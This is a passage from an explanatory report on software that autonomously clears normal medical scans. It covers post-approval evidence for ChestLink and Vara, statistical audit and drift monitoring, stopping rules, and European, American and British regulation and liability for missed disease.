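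Vasilev and colleagues propose that two independent AI products check every film, and that it be cleared only if both classify it as normal. They expect this to reduce the Moscow programme's cost saving only from 43.7% to 40.4%, and to eliminate clinically significant errors. The cost estimate is plausible, but the claim about errors assumes that the two products never miss the same abnormality. In the brain CT study by Fang and colleagues, all six networks missed many of the same faint bleeds. A department could test this cheaply by running a second product on the first one's known misses, such as the 31 from the British trial.

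### ChestLink since its approval

ChestLink was the first fully autonomous imaging product to obtain a European CE mark, according to MedImaging International (2022). It can issue a finished report without a radiologist when a chest X-ray shows no abnormalities. At launch, the company said that it had tested the software under supervision on more than 500,000 X-rays and that ChestLink would report about 30% of cases (Startup Reporter, *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*). The company expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023.

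Almost all public evidence of what happened next comes from the company and its partners. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* says that the software can report 26% of all chest X-rays at a polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, and 40% of those from healthy patients. The 26% figure is over three times the 7.8% in the Danish study, which is believable for a clinic that does routine health checks. In another case study, Oxipit describes a clinic that uses the software both to report X-rays autonomously and to compare radiologists' reports with the AI's findings, with a second review when they disagree.

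In February 2025, Unilabs, a large European diagnostics company, chose Oxipit's products for its chest X-rays. Sorainen, the law firm that advised Oxipit on the deal, says that ChestLink identifies normal films with 99.9% sensitivity. The independent Danish estimate of sensitivity for abnormal films was 99.1%, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was 99.6%. The higher figure may come from healthier patients or a looser definition of abnormal, and buyers should ask which explanation applies.

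Some customers want less autonomy than the CE mark allows. A hospital in Limassol, Cyprus, chose Oxipit after comparing three vendors on more than 700 cases. However, AuntMinnieEurope reports that the hospital will use the software to detect disease, set priorities and draft reports semi-autonomously. In the UK, a human must sign every report, so Nash and colleagues conclude that the law currently prohibits autonomous reporting.

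Sectra, a supplier of hospital imaging systems, agreed to buy Oxipit in a deal due to close in March 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*. Four years after ChestLink's CE mark, nobody appears to have published how many patients have received one of its reports without a radiologist checking it, or how many of those patients later turned out to be ill.

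## Monitoring, return to human reading, and responsibility

If nobody reads a cleared scan, the hospital learns of a missed disease only when the patient falls ill, has another scan or appears in a cancer registry. This can take years, and some misses are never found. Hospitals usually check radiology software against radiologists' reports, but a cleared scan has no report. A department that clears scans therefore has to search for missed disease. It also needs quicker warning signs so that it knows when radiologists should return to reading every scan.

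### Reading a sample of the cleared scans

The most direct check is to have radiologists read some of the cleared scans anyway. The software adds a fixed share of them, say 5%, chosen at random, to the ordinary queue unmarked, so that the reader doesn't know they were classified as normal. If the reader finds disease and a second expert confirms it, the department counts the scan as a miss. Ideally, radiologists read these scans before the normal reports go out, so that the check also protects the patients in the sample.

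Misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. Suppose the usual rate is 1 miss per 1,000 cleared scans and the department wants to notice if that rate doubles. A sample of 9,100 scans will contain an average of about 9 misses at the usual rate and 18 at the doubled rate. If the department treats 15 or more misses as an alarm, it has just under a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. The table applies the same two standards to other changes.

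| Usual miss rate | Rate to notice | Scans to sample | Misses that raise the alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 9,100 | 15 |
| 2.5 per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 | 3,640 | 15 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | 91,000 | 15 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 | 300 | 2 |

Each of the twelve German sites in PRAIM screened about 23,000 women a year. If such a site cleared 60% of examinations and sampled 5% of those, it would read 690 a year and need 13 years to reach 9,100. All twelve sites together would need 13 months. Pooling their samples works for finding a software fault, which affects every site, but it would hide a fault in one site's scanner. These figures assume that the audit reader finds every miss. A reader who found three-quarters of them would have to read about 12,000 examinations.

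A small sample can still reveal a gross failure. The same site would sample 300 scans in about five months, enough to notice a tenfold rise.

Checking the count every month gives the department many chances of a false alarm. A CUSUM chart, a running total long used in factory quality control, deals with this. To detect a doubling of the miss rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000 scans, the department adds 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for each miss, subtracts 0.001 for each clean scan, and never lets the total fall below zero. About 690 clean scans cancel out one miss. The department uses simulation to set an alarm level that keeps false alarms rare.

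It can also sample more heavily just under the go limit, where disease is most likely. If it reads 20% of those scans and 2% of the rest, each miss found near the limit counts as 5 when estimating the total among all cleared scans, and each miss found elsewhere counts as 50. It shouldn't skip the lowest scores, because software that doesn't recognise a kind of tumour may score it very low.

### Registries and later scans

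A cancer registry can reveal misses in scans that nobody sampled. To trace them, the programme has to store each cleared scan's score, go limit and software version. Once the interval between screening rounds has passed, usually two years in Europe, the programme matches the women it screened against the registry. Radiologists then review the old mammograms of those with cancer and judge whether the cancer was visible. The programme mixes in mammograms from healthy women so that hindsight doesn't sway the radiologists.

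The raw count also includes cancers that radiologists would have missed, so a programme needs a baseline from the years when people read everything.

A hospital can detect possible misses sooner by searching for patients whose cleared chest X-ray was followed within, say, 90 days by a CT with a serious finding. This should work well for a collapsed lung, which soon brings the patient back, and less well for a slow-growing tumour. The search also misses patients who go to another hospital, and some of the disease it finds will have developed after the X-ray.

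### Warning signs within days

The scores themselves are available at once. If a site screens 100 women a day and the software normally clears 60% of examinations, chance alone will rarely take the number cleared in a day outside 45 to 75. If a faulty detector made the software clear 90, the site could notice the same day. A rise to 66% could go unnoticed for days, but a monthly check would catch it, because chance would rarely take the share above 63% over a month's 2,000 examinations.

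Departments can also compare the whole distribution of scores with an earlier period. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of scans that used to fall in score band i, and aᵢ is the share that falls there now. Suppose 60% of scans used to be cleared, 35% went to the ordinary queue and 5% got priority, and the shares are now 66%, 30% and 4%. The index is 0.016. Anything under 0.1 counts as stable by a rule of thumb from credit scoring, yet this system now clears 600 more scans in every 10,000. The extra scans probably come from just above the old limit, where the risk is highest among the scans now cleared. A department should therefore set its own alarm levels for the share cleared.

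The system can become unsafe while its scores remain stable. If a new image-processing setting hides small tumours, the software may score a few diseased scans lower while the overall distribution hardly changes. Scores can also shift when nothing is wrong, for example because a programme has started inviting older women.

Many faults start with a known change, so the department can check for them before patients are at risk. Image files normally record the scanner's make, model and software version, and the routing system can send any scan with an unfamiliar combination to a human. When the department tests an AI software update on stored scans, it should look at each scan whose score moves across the go limit, because the new version can clear the same share of scans as the old one without clearing the same scans.

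### Vara's certificate and its monitoring system

Vara's September 2026 certification depends on this kind of monitoring. The software is certified in Class IIb, the second highest of four risk classes under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The certificate covers only organised screening, so a woman with symptoms still needs a radiologist. According to Vara, examinations that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal go to at least one reader.

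Vara says that the monitoring system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), sets and monitors each site's operating point and tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health and daily performance signals. If these move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. In a separate post, Vara adds that ATMON monitors cancer detection and recall rates, and that the company has tracked every case in clinical use since its first in Germany in 2019.

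These are sensible things to watch, but the account comes from the company. Nobody appears to have published ATMON's limits, how often it raises false alarms, or how long it takes to detect a fault. A notified body, an organisation that EU countries authorise to assess devices, examined the product before certification, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not named the body. The same article notes that PRAIM, the company's main evidence, tested software that assisted two readers. Vara's long record of monitoring also comes from sites where radiologists read every mammogram, so the company could check the software against their reports. It won't have those reports for cleared scans.

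At a single site, the cancer detection rate is slow to reveal a problem. With 23,000 women a year and 6 cancers per 1,000, a site would expect to find 138 cancers a year, and chance alone could move that number by about 23 in either direction. If the software began to miss one cancer in ten, the loss of 14 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Monitoring therefore has to rely mainly on ATMON's faster signals, which reveal changes in the scores or equipment rather than missed cancers.

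ATMON also sets the operating point, so a site should ask Vara who approves each change to the limit and whether the site can refuse it.

No screening programme has to adopt the product, and Vara says it expects none to do so straight away. Germany, Vara's largest market, requires two doctors to read each screening mammogram. Vara argues that guideline developers now have an actual product to assess, and that certification makes larger prospective studies possible. Such a study could report what ATMON detected and missed. Vara is also offering ATMON to customers who keep human readers. At those sites, comparing its alarms with radiologists' findings could show how well the alarms work before anyone relies on them.

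### Language models that check the software

Where radiologists do write reports, language models can compare them with the software's output. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, using a commercial triage tool from Viz.ai that looks for bleeding in the brain. The tool had analysed 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals and flagged 1,469 of them. The researchers used nine language models, eight open ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o, to classify whether the conclusion of each radiologist's report described a fresh bleed.

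The researchers combined the models' answers by vote, for instance counting a bleed when at least five of the nine answers were positive. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 reports, mostly ones where the vote of the eight open models differed from the tool's result. They found 236 (14%) too vague or incomplete to answer the question. A conclusion of "no change", for example, doesn't show whether the patient had a bleed before.

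On the remaining 1,490 reports, the best model, Llama 3.3, correctly classified 85% of those that described a bleed and 72% of those that didn't. The smallest model did no better than guessing. These were deliberately hard cases, so accuracy on ordinary reports should be higher. Several models made some of the same errors, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the models make. For instance, the instructions didn't mention the scalp, and models often mistook a bruise there for bleeding inside the skull.

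Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than a single one, but the evidence is weak. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the triage tool's agreement was 0.52 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.56 to 0.57 with the groups' answers. Higher agreement does not show that the groups were more accurate, because the tool may have been wrong. On the reports that people had checked, a single model, Llama 3.3, did best.

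The radiologists had also seen the tool's result before they wrote their reports, so its mistakes may have influenced the text the researchers used to judge it. Nobody recorded how many scans the tool failed to process. A clearing system needs that number because each failed scan has to reach a human.

The method can't check a cleared scan directly, because there is no report to read. It could still compare the software with radiologists on retained scans and the audit sample, and search later reports for disease in patients whose earlier scan was cleared. Separately trained networks, as in the Ensembled Monitoring Model, can check a cleared image without a report, though they may miss the same findings as the software.

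### Stopping and taking the work back

Before launching automatic routing, a department needs to decide what will make it stop. The table shows invented rules for a breast screening site with 100 examinations a day, a normal clearing rate of 60% and an expected miss rate of 1 per 1,000.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A score is missing, or the scanner or software version is not on the approved list | A radiologist reads that scan |
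| The daily number cleared is below 45 or above 75 | Clearing stops the same day |
| The monthly share cleared is below 57% or above 63% | A radiologist and a physicist investigate within a week |
| The audit finds two misses in a block of 300 sampled scans | Clearing stops |
| A cleared scan turns out to show disease that any reader would have noticed | Clearing stops until the department knows why |

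The daily rule would stop the system by chance less than once a year, which is acceptable because a stop only adds some extra reading.

Automatic clearing should be easier to stop than to restart. Any radiologist or radiographer on duty should be able to switch it off without asking permission. The department should need approval from the group that set the go limit to raise it or to restart clearing after a stop. After a fault, the software can run silently while radiologists read every scan, until its scores look right again. The manufacturer should not be able to change the limit or install an update without the department's consent.

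Switching the system off protects future patients, but people still need to read the scans it cleared while it was faulty. If a fault lasts three weeks, this site has about 900 mammograms to read again. The site can hold its result letters for a few days so that some women get a corrected result in their first letter instead of a frightening second one.

A return to human reading also requires enough radiologists. At a site that screens 23,000 women a year, resuming full double reading would bring back 27,600 readings a year. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds for a normal-tagged mammogram, that is about six hours a week, which one site could probably manage. But a faulty update could stop automatic clearing at many sites at once. If Vara cleared 60% of the 250,000 examinations it says it handles each month, stopping at every site would bring back 3,250 hours of reading a month, enough to occupy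 about 20 radiologists full-time.

The site may no longer have those radiologists. German and British programmes expect each screening reader to interpret about 5,000 examinations a year to stay in practice. With double reading, the site has 46,000 readings a year, enough to keep nine readers above that minimum. If the software clears 60% of examinations and two people read the rest, 18,400 readings remain, enough for three readers. Vara compares its product to an aircraft's autopilot, which returns control to the pilots for landing, but the comparison holds only if the programme still has enough radiologists to take over. A programme that wants to be able to stop using the software has to pay for some spare readers, which reduces the saving, or use the audit sample to keep more readers in practice.

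### What European law allows

EU device law permits the sale of software that reports scans no radiologist has read, as the certificates for ChestLink and Vara show. The manufacturer has to keep monitoring its product and report serious incidents to the authorities. Vara's earlier products, which assisted radiologists, were also in Class IIb, so the risk class didn't rise when the software began reporting scans without a radiologist.

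Some of these duties may become lighter. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal of December 2025 under which manufacturers of Class IIb devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of annually after the first year. The deadline for reporting certain serious incidents would move from 15 to 30 days. At a site that clears 60 mammograms a day, the extra 15 days could allow several hundred more scans to be cleared before the authorities learn of a fault, unless the site has already stopped by itself.

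The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains that an AI product counts as high-risk if it falls under device law and needs assessment by a notified body, as most diagnostic imaging software does. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it.

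The article doesn't require a person to check every result, apart from a special rule for biometric identification. Clearing scans that no person has read therefore seems compatible with it if competent people monitor the system and can stop it. Vara presents ATMON as the oversight required by the Act. But ATMON is software, so a site would still have to name people who receive its warnings and have the authority to act on them.

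The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start of the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms the new date. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. A clearing product launched before August 2028 might therefore stay outside Article 14 for some time.

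Lawmakers are still arguing about how much of the AI Act should apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, keeps both the AI Act and device law in place but lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law gives equal protection. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that in December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked for AI rules adapted to medical devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

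TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against using the reform of EU device law to take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a financial interest because they earn money from testing, but a system that clears scans would still lose a safeguard if lawmakers dropped the Act's oversight duty without an equivalent in device law.

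A European certificate allows a company to sell the product for this use, but national screening rules and radiation protection law still determine who has to read the images.

### American and British rules

In the US, the FDA has a separate category for radiology triage software. Its regulation describes a device that helps to prioritise images and notifies clinicians, but "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The software can move an urgent scan forward, but ordinary reading remains the default for every scan.

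A company could apply for authorisation in a new category, as the maker of IDx-DR did. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and in 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images. No radiology product appears to have similar permission to report scans that no clinician has read. Federal quality rules are a further obstacle for mammograms, because they require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images.

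American companies are moving towards automated drafts instead. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, a tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but doesn't allow it to sell the product.

In the UK, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer, usually an NHS trust, to ensure that each exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation. The employer must entitle a trained person to do this, which rules out software. This is why an NHS department can use AI to reorder chest X-rays but can't leave them unread. A trust can authorise the doctor who ordered the X-ray, instead of a radiologist, to make and record the evaluation. It could in principle combine an AI result with that doctor's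 own reading, though such doctors are usually less skilled at reading X-rays than radiologists.

The regulations cover X-rays, mammograms and CT, but not MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. A trust that left MRI or ultrasound scans unread would still owe its patients reasonable care.

### Who answers for a missed disease

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which software cleared a scan with no human reading and missed a disease. Under general legal principles, the patient could make a claim against the hospital or screening programme, the manufacturer, or possibly the clinicians who approved the limit.

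The hospital is the most obvious target for a legal claim because it chose to leave the scan unread. It could be negligent if it used the software on patients the certificate doesn't cover, set the limit without local testing, or ignored a warning. If it did none of these things, a single miss doesn't prove negligence, just as a radiologist can miss a faint tumour without being careless.

The manufacturer may be liable if the product is defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. The patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. However, a miss may not be a defect. If the manufacturer says that its product misses 1 in 1,000 scans, and that is accurate,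 a patient whose scan is missed has been harmed by a product working as described. Strict liability might not help her unless a court decides that people are entitled to expect more.

The patient also has to show that the missing human reading changed the outcome. Since radiologists miss some of the cancers that software clears, a hospital could argue that its radiologist would have missed the tumour too. Experts can assess that argument only if the hospital has kept the image, score, limit and software version.

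Radiologists can hardly be blamed for misreading a scan they never saw, but those who helped set the limits might have to defend them. That could discourage good clinicians from joining the group that sets the limits, so the hospital should state in writing that it takes responsibility for the group's decisions. It should also agree with the manufacturer on who pays when the software fails. The company behind IDx-DR accepted liability for its system's performance, and the American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous AI should accept such liability.

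The people running a programme that clears scans know in advance that it will miss a few patients, and roughly how many, but not which ones. It would be fairer to compensate these patients from a common fund, paid for out of the programme's savings, than to make each one prove that somebody was at fault.

### The positions of professional bodies

Radiologists' organisations accept AI as an aid but have been wary of letting it work alone. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Their letter is old for this technology and predates the large screening studies. The demand for surveillance still applies, because better software doesn't make misses among unread scans easier to find.

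In 2024 the two organisations joined the Canadian, European, and Australian and New Zealand societies in a statement on buying and monitoring AI tools. It covers how to check that a product stays safe in use and how to judge whether it is suitable for autonomous work. In its ethical principles, the Australian and New Zealand college places liability mainly with the medical practitioner, but accepts that the manufacturer and the hospital that chose the system may share it. That fits a radiologist who uses AI to help read a scan, but the hospital and the manufacturer should be mainly liable for a scan that no practitioner has seen.
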